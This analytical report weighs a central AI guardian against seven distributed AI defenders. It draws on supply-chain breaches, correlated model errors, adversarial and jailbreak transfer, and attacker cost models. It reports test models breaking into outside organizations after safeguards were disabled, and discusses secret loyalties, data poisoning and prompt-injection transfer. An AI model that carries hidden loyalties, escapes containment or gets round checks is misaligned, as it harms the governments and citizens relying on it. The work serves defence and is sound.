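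Those three companies would most likely supply the base models for any group of defenders. If seven governments divided their orders among them, the owners would see three independent developers, but an attacker would notice that all seven defenders depend on the same data vendor.

The attackers are known to have stolen things, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered the data Mercor delivered. Altering it would have been harder than stealing it, because each developer filters and tests what it buys. But developers use commissioned data like this in the later stages of training, where Banerjee and Aarne think tampering gives an attacker more precise control. One tampered batch could also affect several developers' models, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiments.

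According to press reports relayed by Fortune (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026), the unauthorized group that reached Anthropic's defensive model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April also used information stolen in the Mercor breach to work out where the model was. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. If the reports are right, a compromised scanner led to the compromise of a library and then of a data vendor, whose files helped the group find a closely guarded model. An owner who traced only direct suppliers would have found the contractor but not the scanner, the library or the data vendor.

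### A second compromise of the same supplier

After March, LiteLLM's owners brought in outside investigators, replaced their credentials and rebuilt the way they publish software. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally made public on 27 May. Staff soon noticed and removed the key from view, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used it to gain the account owner's powers over LiteLLM's code, and on 21 October published an altered version.

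The company missed the intruder for eleven days, then noticed the bad release in less than an hour and a half. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen credentials. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

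LiteLLM had its own voting rule for releases, but the attacker was able to satisfy it. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen several staff members' credentials and used one set to request the release and another to approve it. Wang adds that an intruder with the owner's powers could have removed the rule altogether.

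A council of AI defenders could have the same weakness. If one administrator can change how many votes an action needs, or issue new signing keys to the members, that administrator's account is a shared component, and an attacker who controls it doesn't have to subvert four defenders. Owners should include the system that counts the votes when they trace dependencies.

### Testers who work for several developers

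Outside testers are easy to leave off the list because a defender can run without them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations while the same company, Irregular, was testing the models' hacking abilities. Some of the break-ins happened as early as April. The developers had switched off the models' safeguards for these tests. Irregular had meant to keep the models off the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

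The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that the real danger was the industry's reliance on a single small company, and says the mistake lasted for months. It includes an earlier break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the same story. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) treats the Hugging Face break-in as separate, and connects Irregular to a different incident that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August.

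Three rival developers had all given Irregular, a small company, access to their models and trusted it to contain them. Nobody attacked Irregular, and its mistake did not make any model disloyal. But if a tester in that position also certified defensive AI systems as free of secret loyalties, an attacker who corrupted it could get subverted models approved for several governments at once. Each government might take the certificate as independent confirmation that its system was sound.

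### Many organizations defending themselves with one model

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a shared defensive AI. Through it, Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the Linux Foundation, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Together they supply the chips, cloud services and operating systems in the dependency table, as well as software meant to protect them.

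Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. It announced in June that the project was adding about 150 organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Many partners also use the model to write repairs and check new software before release.

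These organizations decide for themselves what to do with the model's findings, so Glasswing is not a central guardian. But if somebody had given the model a secret loyalty, it could overlook selected flaws, or introduce new ones through its repairs, at several layers of the same stack. Two defenders that had chosen different cloud providers and operating systems might still depend on software that the same model had inspected. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with Mythos Preview, and the partners are better equipped than most to check its work. But Anthropic describes verifying and repairing the flaws as the new bottleneck, so the partners may not have time to check all of it.

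Whether such a program makes a group of defenders safer depends on how many of them an attacker must subvert. Suppose a shared model cuts each of seven defenders' own chance of being subverted from 10% to 5%, but adds a 1% chance that an attacker subverts all seven through it. The chance that at least one is subverted drops from 52% to 31%, while the chance that a majority are rises from 0.27% to about 1%. The owners should probably accept the shared model for screening DNA orders, where an attacker needs only one defender. It would make a joint power to cut countries off from the network less safe, because an attacker would need a majority to use that power.

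Defenders can also lose access to a shared model. Anthropic reports that the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of its other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a foreign government's defenders all depended on one American model, a single order could disable them, and an attacker with influence in Washington could bring this about without compromising the software. Defenders may only rely on one model temporarily, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months of its June announcement.

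### The dispute over monocultures

Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is dangerous for everyone to run the same software. In 2003 Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, which argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products had created a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one attack works on most of them, and that this threatened national security. Two years later, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer saw only two ways to respond: owners could embrace uniformity so that they can manage every machine in the same way, or avoid it so that some machines survive an attack.

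Geer illustrated the danger with a simple calculation. If each of y machines has a probability x of infection, and an infection that gets into one spreads to all the others, the chance of losing everything is

P = 1 − (1 − x)ʸ

A company with 5,000 computers then has a 50% chance of losing them all when each computer's own risk is only about 1 in 7,200. By the same formula, seven defenders with a 10% risk each would all fall together 52% of the time, so an attacker who needed a majority would have no more trouble than one who needed a single defender. This is the worst case, in which the seven owners give the attacker seven separate ways in and nothing stops the spread.

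In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier revisited the argument he had helped make and found three flaws in it. First, he thought it exaggerated how alike computers are. The Storm worm, a program that spread from machine to machine, infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because even computers with the same software have different settings, updates and surrounding networks.

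The shared-component formula can allow for this. Suppose the attacker again has a 5% chance of compromising the component, but doing so only raises the chance of subverting each of the seven defenders from 10% to 30%, instead of handing over all seven. The chance that a majority falls is then about 0.9%, less than half the guardian's 2%. If the chance against each defender rises to 50% instead, a majority falls 2.8% of the time, which is worse than the guardian. So the local differences Schneier described could decide which design is safer. They protect less against a state, which can study seven chosen targets and adapt its attack to each, than against a worm that attacks every machine the same way.

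Schneier's second point was that diversity requires money and expertise. He thought a single operating system locked down by experts was far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. This is close to the argument for a single guardian, and it is strongest where good staff are scarce. Among seven governments, the poorer ones might be safer with a well-run common system than with an unusual one that nobody there fully understands, though the others could still choose diversity.

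Finally, Schneier argued that having only a few alternatives achieves very little: "In monoculture terms, two is little better than one." Each additional product also brings its own flaws, so a mixed network can be as weak as its weakest part if an attacker needs only one failure. The weakest part matters less when the attacker needs a majority, but Schneier was still right about two, because if two suppliers serve seven defenders, one of them must serve at least four, which is a majority.

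Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), thought that whether uniform software helps depends on the kind of attack. It helps against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can choose the right settings once for everyone. Against attacks that exploit programming errors, they recommended automated diversity, in which a computer slightly rearranges each copy of a program so that an attack designed for one copy fails on another. Both measures help little when users trust a source they shouldn't. SolarWinds' customers correctly installed a genuine update from a supplier they trusted, and a poisoned base model would pass into every defender built on it in the same way.

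Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used simulations to test whether software diversity makes a network more secure. They modelled each application, library function and operating-system function as a separate point that an attacker could compromise, with links wherever one used or communicated with another. They compared networks running identical software with networks running a mixture. Diversity did not always help. Its effect depended largely on how many flaws the alternatives contained, so replacing good software with worse could leave the whole network less secure.

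The same thing happens in the seven-defender example. The table is based on the assumptions that subverting a supplier's model subverts every defender using it, and that the attacker has a 10% chance of subverting each remaining defender directly.

| Suppliers and their customers | Chance of subverting each supplier | Chance that a majority falls |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all seven | 1% | 1.3% |
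| Two suppliers, serving 4 and 3 | 1% each | 1.6% |
| Three suppliers, serving 3, 2 and 2 | 1% each | 0.8% |
| Two suppliers, serving 4 and 3 | 1% and 10% | 4.6% |
| Three suppliers, serving 3, 2 and 2 | 1%, 10% and 10% | 3.1% |

Adding a second supplier that is just as secure makes the group slightly easier to subvert. The first supplier still controls a majority, and an attacker who subverts the second gets most of the votes needed for a majority. A third equally secure supplier brings the risk below that of a single supplier. But if the newcomers are ten times as easy to subvert as the original, the owners would be safer with the original alone. A government that insists on a domestic model for the sake of independence could therefore weaken the joint vote if its own developers are much less careful.

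Chen and colleagues also found that, where diversity does help, it helps more at several layers than at one, which is a reason to distrust a group that has diversified only its models. The two most effective defences in their simulations were reducing the number of flaws an attacker could exploit and blocking every connection not explicitly authorized, and neither requires diverse software. The simulations modelled ordinary computer networks, and nobody has run the equivalent for AI defenders.

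They also found that analysts overestimate how hard the attacker must work when they assume that different products have unrelated flaws. The table is based on the same assumption about suppliers. If three developers had no supplier in common but the same trick worked on all their models, the true risk with three suppliers would be higher than 0.8%.

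## How alike separately trained AI defenders are

Developers with no supplier in common may still produce models that fail alike, because they train similar designs on much of the same public text. Shared failures can have very different causes. Two defenders that screen DNA orders might both miss a dangerous sequence because they lack the necessary knowledge of biology. They might also both clear a smuggler's order because it was worded to deceive AI models, or because somebody had given each of them a secret loyalty to the smuggler. Researchers know most about mistakes caused by lack of knowledge, since any test with an answer key produces thousands of them.

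### Measuring shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a misleading measure of how alike they are, because accurate models often agree by both being right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two models that are each right half the time, also with unrelated mistakes, match on only 50%, even though they are just as alike as the first pair.

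Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard correction for this. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the share of matching results expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Their similarity is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If the two models with 90% accuracy actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means they match no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. This formula treats two different wrong answers as a match, so Goel and colleagues adapted it to count them as a disagreement. Their version also uses the probability each model gave to each answer.

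Other researchers calculate an ordinary correlation between the models' errors. If each model is wrong on a share p of questions, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, they are both wrong on 1% of questions when their errors are uncorrelated and on 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

### Accurate models make more similar mistakes

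*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

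Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Owners of defenders could use the same comparison to look for shared components that their suppliers have not disclosed.

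Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas unrelated rankings would have shut out fewer than 1%. Some of the agreement between rankings must reflect who was suited to the job. Still, if one defender wrongly suspected a laboratory, the others could easily suspect it too, so a vote might protect the laboratory less than it would if the defenders judged independently.

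Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes were more alike among more accurate models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers, so that a company's own variants could not create the pattern.

Nobody has established what causes this trend. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their early analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to make models differ. Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, but isolating its effect would require comparing leading models trained on different data.

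Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported an even higher figure for forecasts, an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known, and defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

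This measure makes the models look more alike than they are, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1. But all three models did overestimate how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that shared bias.

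### Newer models

Newer models show the same pattern in most tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express this as a number of independent judges, Hossain and colleagues used the formula

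n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Seven judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 1.6. The formula describes how much information the judges add when their results are averaged, and it does not predict how often a majority will be wrong.

Buying models from different companies made little difference to how alike their errors were. Across a wider set of leading models, those from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models with a common method for teaching preferences and found that this did not make their errors more alike.

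*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found a similar result in forecasting. The strongest general-purpose models made tightly correlated predictions, while xAI's Grok 4 differed more from the rest. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest model to replace in the best combination of models.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is an exception. The errors of its two best models, Claude and Gemini, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the errors of weaker models had correlations of around 0.90 with one another. The study used only 62 tasks, far fewer than the leaderboard studies, but it is a reason not to assume the best models are alike at everything.

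Errors in the answer key could also make good models look alike, because models that give the true answer are all marked wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models each disagree with the key on 8% of questions, about the average for the three judges, and their real mistakes are unrelated. If 2% of the key's entries were wrong, the models' measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.2. About 5% of the entries would have to be wrong to produce the full correlation of 0.56.

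Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the answer key's entries at random and found little change, but they used weaker models, whose many real mistakes make a faulty key matter less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimation questions, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%. Faulty keys therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, but they could explain much of it among the most accurate models.

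### Choosing models that fail differently

A council's owners could try to pick models that make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether a model's ordinary writing reveals which other models it will fail with. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the answers using a file-compression program, which needs less space to store two texts together if they contain the same patterns. They corrected for similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

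Tieman and Markou then gave the models ten unrelated tests and measured how often pairs gave the same wrong answers, corrected for chance. The pairs whose writing was most alike scored 0.167, and the least alike scored 0.086. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their texts instead, the scores were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. After controlling for ability and meaning, the link between writing patterns and shared errors was modest, but it ran in the same direction on all ten tests.

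This method needs only a model's output, so governments could use it without showing one another their weights or training data. No one has yet shown that it makes a group safer, because Tieman and Markou compared existing models in pairs and did not assemble groups. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

Another option is to mix strong models with weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The mixed group did best on a second set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage.

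Comparing models in pairs can also miss the failures that matter most to a council, which are those where every model is wrong at once. If three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. The pairwise figures would be the same in both cases.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, owners who want to know how often four of their seven defenders will fail together should count those cases directly.

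### Inputs that deceive several models

An attacker looks for inputs that cause mistakes, so a small shared weakness can matter much more than it does in ordinary use. The earlier 0.27% chance of subverting a majority was for seven independent defenders. In the next table, each defender's average risk is still 10%, but some attacks work on most models and others on hardly any. The figures come from the beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model such variation. Other patterns with the same correlation would give different results.

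| Correlation between defenders | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that a majority falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 8.2% |

A correlation of about 0.1 between defenders' failures is enough to make a majority of them as easy to subvert as the central guardian, which has a 2% risk. For powers that a single defender can abuse, similarity helps slightly because the failures are concentrated in fewer attacks.

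This table depends on whether an attack transfers, meaning that somebody can prepare it on one model and then use it on another. Correlations between the mistakes models make when nobody is attacking them don't measure this directly, so they can't simply go into the table. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on where the attacker interferes. Attacks that change the input, such as the wording of a request, can transfer, but attacks that change the numbers a model uses internally to represent the input mostly do not.

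Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two networks that give the same answer to every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. Any input that misleads one also misleads the other. But a change to the internal numbers that harms the first network has a different effect on the second. If the second arrangement is a random rotation of the first, the change is as likely to help as to harm, and its effect is usually tiny. With 4,000 internal dimensions, the effect would average about 1% of its size in the first network.

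Their experiments on image classifiers and small language models fitted this explanation, although attacks on the internals of language models gave unstable results. Internal attacks did transfer among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model. Seven governments' customized versions of the same downloadable model could therefore share weaknesses that models from separate developers would not, even if each government trained its version on different data.

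*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also reports that, across 380 pairings of 20 downloadable language models, attacks meant to get past safety rules transferred more predictably between models that represented text in similar ways. No pair with very similar representations resisted transfer, though some dissimilar pairs were vulnerable to the same strong attacks.

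The evidence on AI agents is mixed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), based on a large public competition, found that successful attacks often transferred between models, and warned of correlated failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), based on another competition, cautions that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have made the models look more alike than they were.

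*APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attempts to make an AI agent send money without permission, testing each on 14 models. Only 83 attempts worked on any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one, four worked on at least four, and none worked on more than five. An attacker might do better by adapting an attempt to each model, which replaying does not allow. But the result suggests that models can differ in their resistance to a harmful action even when their ordinary mistakes are similar.

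### Hardening every defender the same way

In adversarial training, developers train a model on deceptive inputs so that it learns to resist them. If this works well for one defender, a treaty might require it for all seven, but research on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, gives a reason for caution.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied the same form of adversarial training to 36 classifier designs. They then altered 2,000 pictures to deceive one classifier and tested how well others could still identify them. The table shows the average share of altered pictures that the other classifiers identified correctly.

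| Model used to prepare the attack | Hardened target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% | 33% |
| Hardened | 13% | 27% |

Hardening models with adversarial training made them more resistant to attacks prepared on ordinary models, but less resistant to attacks prepared on other hardened models. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches different models to rely on similar features of a picture, which leaves them with similar weaknesses.

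Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, point out that tests like the one by Awad and colleagues allow fairly large changes to each picture, which can confuse many classifiers simply by damaging the image. When Wang and colleagues allowed changes only a quarter as large, attacks prepared on one hardened classifier succeeded against another about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% for attacks prepared directly on the target. The shared weakness was still there, but much smaller than the 13% figure suggests.

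Attacks carried over far more often between defences of another kind, which clean a picture before passing it to the classifier. Wang and colleagues prepared attacks on one cleaning program and tried them against eight others. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time, even though the programs worked in different ways and most protected well against an ordinary attack. All the systems used the same classifier after cleaning, but Wang and colleagues argue that this alone cannot explain the result, because attacks prepared on weak cleaning programs mostly failed against the strongest ones.

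They also tested systems that answer questions about pictures, changing only the part that processes the image. Attacks prepared on an ordinary version almost never worked on three hardened versions. Attacks prepared on one hardened version worked on the others 6% to 12% of the time, close to the 13% to 14% success rate of a direct attack.

Hardening every defender by the same method can make each one safer but the group less independent. Suppose a common method halves each defender's risk of being subverted from 10% to 5% but raises the correlation between defenders from 0 to 0.2. The chance that at least one is subverted drops from 52% to 20%, but the chance that a majority is subverted rises from 0.27% to 1.7%. The method would have to cut each defender's risk to about 1% to keep the majority vote as safe as before.

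Wang and colleagues want developers to treat differences in vulnerability as a security goal in its own right. Using different kinds of defence might achieve this, but they did not test whether attacks that beat one kind also beat another. The conflict also concerns how developers train and protect the models. Requiring every owner to vet staff or disconnect sensitive machines from the internet would not make the models rely on the same features.

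Most of this evidence on hardening comes from image classifiers attacked with tiny changes to pictures. A defender that reads orders and intelligence reports works with text, which an attacker can't change in quite the same way. The results are a good reason to test whether attacks prepared on one hardened language model also work on others, but they don't establish how large the problem would be.

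### Secret loyalties and mutual checking

Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a secret loyalty. A shared gap in biology knowledge can come from ordinary training on similar data, but someone has to install a secret loyalty. Banerjee therefore expects secret loyalties in different companies' models to be largely unrelated. Similar models might react similarly to the same tampered data, but the experiments on shared mistakes did not test this. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked on models of several sizes, but one team had trained all of them, so this did not test separately trained models either.

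Shared mistakes could still make a secret loyalty harder to discover, because a model may not notice another's errors if it makes the same ones. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

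Suppose six honest defenders examine a subverted one, and each has a 50% chance of missing the problem. If their mistakes are independent, all six will miss it 1.6% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, under the same model as before, all six will miss it 23% of the time. A weaker AI that makes different mistakes could therefore be worth adding as a checker, even if it would be a poor choice to run the defence itself.

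## Which attacker prefers which architecture

An attacker who can choose a target tends to prefer the one with the higher return on attack, which is the expected gain divided by the cost. A weak defender may therefore not be worth attacking if subverting it would gain the attacker little.

### Return on attack

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, built a model of security spending around the return on attack. They treat a network as a set of positions an attacker can reach, such as control of a web server or of a customer database. Each position carries a reward, and an attack is a route through several of them. The defender has a fixed budget to spread over the steps. If the defender spends d on a step with attack surface w, the step costs the attacker d/w. They compare this to walling off a hallway, where the same number of bricks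 makes a lower wall if the hallway is wider. The attacker's return is

return = (total reward along the route) / (total of d/w along the route)

The defender tries to make the attacker's best available return as small as possible.

If only one position has value, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on a perimeter around it, where the attack surface is smallest. If several positions have value, the defender has to spread the budget. In one example, a database is worth more to the attacker than the web server in front of it. If the defender spends everything on the database, the attacker can take the web server without spending anything, which is an unlimited return. Spending everything on the web server gives the attacker a return of 5, and splitting the budget evenly between the two reduces it to 1.

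A central guardian is close to the case with a single prize. Suppose total control is worth 100 to the attacker, the guardian's owners spend B on security, and every attack surface is 1. The return is 100/B. If seven defenders each hold a seventh of the value and get a seventh of the budget, the return on attacking any of them is still 100/B, so dividing the defence makes no difference. But if control of a majority is worth the full 100, the attacker can subvert four defenders for 4B/7, and the return rises to 175/B. The seven owners would have to spend a total of 1.75 times the guardian's budget to bring the return back to 100/B.

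This result is less favourable to distributed defence than the earlier probabilities because the model assumes that every attack the attacker pays for succeeds. If attacks can fail, the attacker must succeed four times, and each additional attack raises the risk of failing at least once. The model therefore fits best where money reliably buys access, while the probabilities fit best where even a well-funded attempt may fail.

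Barth and colleagues' main result is that a defender who starts out knowing nothing, and gradually moves money towards the routes attackers have used, does almost as well over many rounds as one who knew the whole system and chose the best fixed plan. The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move money freely. A guardian's owners can't count on the first condition, since there may be no next round after an attacker takes control. Seven defenders confined to their own territories could survive a loss and learn from it, but their governments would find it hard to move staff and money across borders. The result also requires the defender to see each attack afterwards, but a successful subversion is hidden.

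### What control is worth

In the earlier example, the attacker had a 2% chance of subverting the guardian and a 10% chance against each of the seven defenders. If total control is again worth 100, an attack on the guardian has an expected gain of

0.02 × 100 = 2

Suppose each defender is worth a seventh of the total, as it might be to someone who sells smugglers safe passage through each country's checks. Attacking all seven then has an expected gain of

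7 × 0.10 × (100/7) = 10

If an attacker's gain is proportional to the share of defenders it subverts, the total number of defenders cancels out, so dividing the defence doesn't help. The seven defenders are then the better target unless each is as secure as the guardian.

An attacker who wants to cut a rival country off from the network must subvert at least four of the seven defenders. If success is worth 100, the 0.27% chance of subverting a majority gives an expected gain of 0.27, compared with about 2 from attacking the guardian, so this attacker prefers the guardian. If the defenders share a component that has a 5% chance of giving the attacker all seven, the expected gain from attacking them rises to 5.3 and the attacker prefers the defenders. If the guardian uses the same component, the expected gain from attacking it rises to 6.9 and the attacker prefers the guardian again.

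Most attackers would probably fall between these extremes. If the value of control rises with the square of the share of defenders held, two of the seven are worth 8 instead of 29, and the seven offer an expected gain of 2.3, close to the guardian's 2. Alternatively, some of the value may lie in powers that each defender holds alone, while the rest requires a majority. If s is the share that individual defenders hold, the expected gain is

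10s + 0.27(1 − s)

This equals 2 when s is about 18%, so the seven are the less attractive target only if their separate powers add up to less than about a fifth of what the attacker wants.

### Changing costs and the number of attempts

These gains don't account for the resources each attack takes. With proportional gains, attacking an ordinary defender gives a better return than attacking the guardian if it takes less than 71% of the resources, which seems likely. An attacker who needs a majority has a much harder time. They can stop once four defenders have resisted, so they make about 4.4 attacks on average, but each attack would have to take about 3% of the resources needed to attack the guardian to offer the same return.

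The assumption of one attempt per target matters even more. In the next table, the attacker tries every target the same number of times, the attempts are independent, nobody notices them, and subverted defenders stay subverted.

| Attempts on each target | Chance that the guardian falls | Chance that a majority of the seven falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 9.2% |
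| 5 | 9.6% | 31% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |

A second attempt doubles the attacker's chance of subverting the guardian but makes the attacker ten times as likely to subvert a majority of the seven defenders, because it improves the odds against all seven at once. By the third attempt, the majority is easier to subvert than the guardian. The table overstates the danger if a defender that resists one attempt is likely to resist the next for the same reason.

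It also leaves out the risk of being caught. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed, which ends the campaign, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying. Against the guardian, 1.9% of attempts succeed unnoticed, so the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is 1.9/(1.9 + 5), or 28%. Against each ordinary defender it is 9.5/(9.5 + 5), or 65.5%, so the chance of subverting a majority of four before being caught is 18%. The majority is therefore again harder to subvert than the guardian. The two designs are equally safe when the chance that an attempt ends the campaign is about 1.5%. Below that level, an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely has a better chance against the seven defenders.

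### Five attackers

The table applies these results to the three attackers described at the start, and then to an insider and a saboteur. It assumes the guardian is better protected than any one of the seven defenders.

| Attacker | Would rather face | What would reverse the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Single-system attacker | The guardian | A goal that needs only one defender, or defenders more than seven times as easy to subvert as the guardian |
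| Supplier attacker | The seven, if one supplier reaches at least four | A guardian that depends on the same supplier |
| Campaign state that wants a joint power | The guardian | An insecure shared component, or many attempts that nobody notices |
| Campaign state that wants data or local favours | The seven | Defenders that are each as secure as the guardian |
| Insider | The guardian | A goal inside the insider's own country, or control over how votes are counted |
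| Saboteur who needs one gap | The seven | Neighbours that can take over a failed defender's work |
| Saboteur who needs everything down | The guardian | A vendor that can disable all seven |

The single-system attacker's preference for the guardian depends on its goal. If gains are proportional to the share of defenders subverted, attacking one ordinary defender has an expected gain of 1.4, compared with 2 for the guardian. If the attacker needs a majority, subverting one defender gains nothing. But a group that wants to ship a pathogen out of one country needs to subvert only that country's defender, and its chance of doing so is 10%, compared with 2% for the guardian.

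The supplier attacker's preference depends on who buys from the supplier. An attacker with a 5% chance of compromising a supplier used by all seven defenders has an expected gain of 5 against them, and nothing against a guardian that makes the component itself. If the guardian also buys from that supplier, the expected gain is 5 against either architecture. Compromising a supplier that serves only three of the seven doesn't give the attacker a majority, but an attacker whose gains are proportional to the number of defenders compromised can still expect about 2.

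The campaign state is the attacker most able to keep trying and least likely to stop when somebody notices. If one attempt in twenty is noticed but only a quarter of those discoveries stop the state, its chances of success are about 60% for subverting the guardian and 61% for subverting a majority of the seven defenders. These chances are so close that a small change in detection or security could decide which design it would rather face.

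An insider already has access to one system, so the main consideration is how much power that system has. An engineer with a 30% chance of altering the model they work on has an expected gain of 30 at the guardian and about 4 at one of seven defenders, or zero if an attacker gains nothing without controlling a majority. Insiders may also be the most common attackers. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on hidden goals in AI models, points out that few people both hold an extreme ideology and have the access to install it, whereas most employees of an AI company are self-interested and have that access.

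The exception is a head of government who wants more power at home. Dividing control among governments protects them from one another much better than it protects citizens from their own government. A president planning a coup needs only his own country's defender, not four of the seven, and its staff already work for him. An international guardian whose engineers and inspectors come from several countries could be harder for him to subvert.

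Sabotage is easier than subversion, so its chances of success should be higher. Suppose a saboteur has a 20% chance of disabling the guardian and a 40% chance of disabling each of the seven defenders. The chance of disabling at least one defender is 97%, which suits a group that needs only one gap, anywhere. The chance of disabling at least four, enough to stop a joint decision, is 29%. The chance of disabling all seven is only 0.16%, so a saboteur who wants a worldwide outage has better odds against the guardian.

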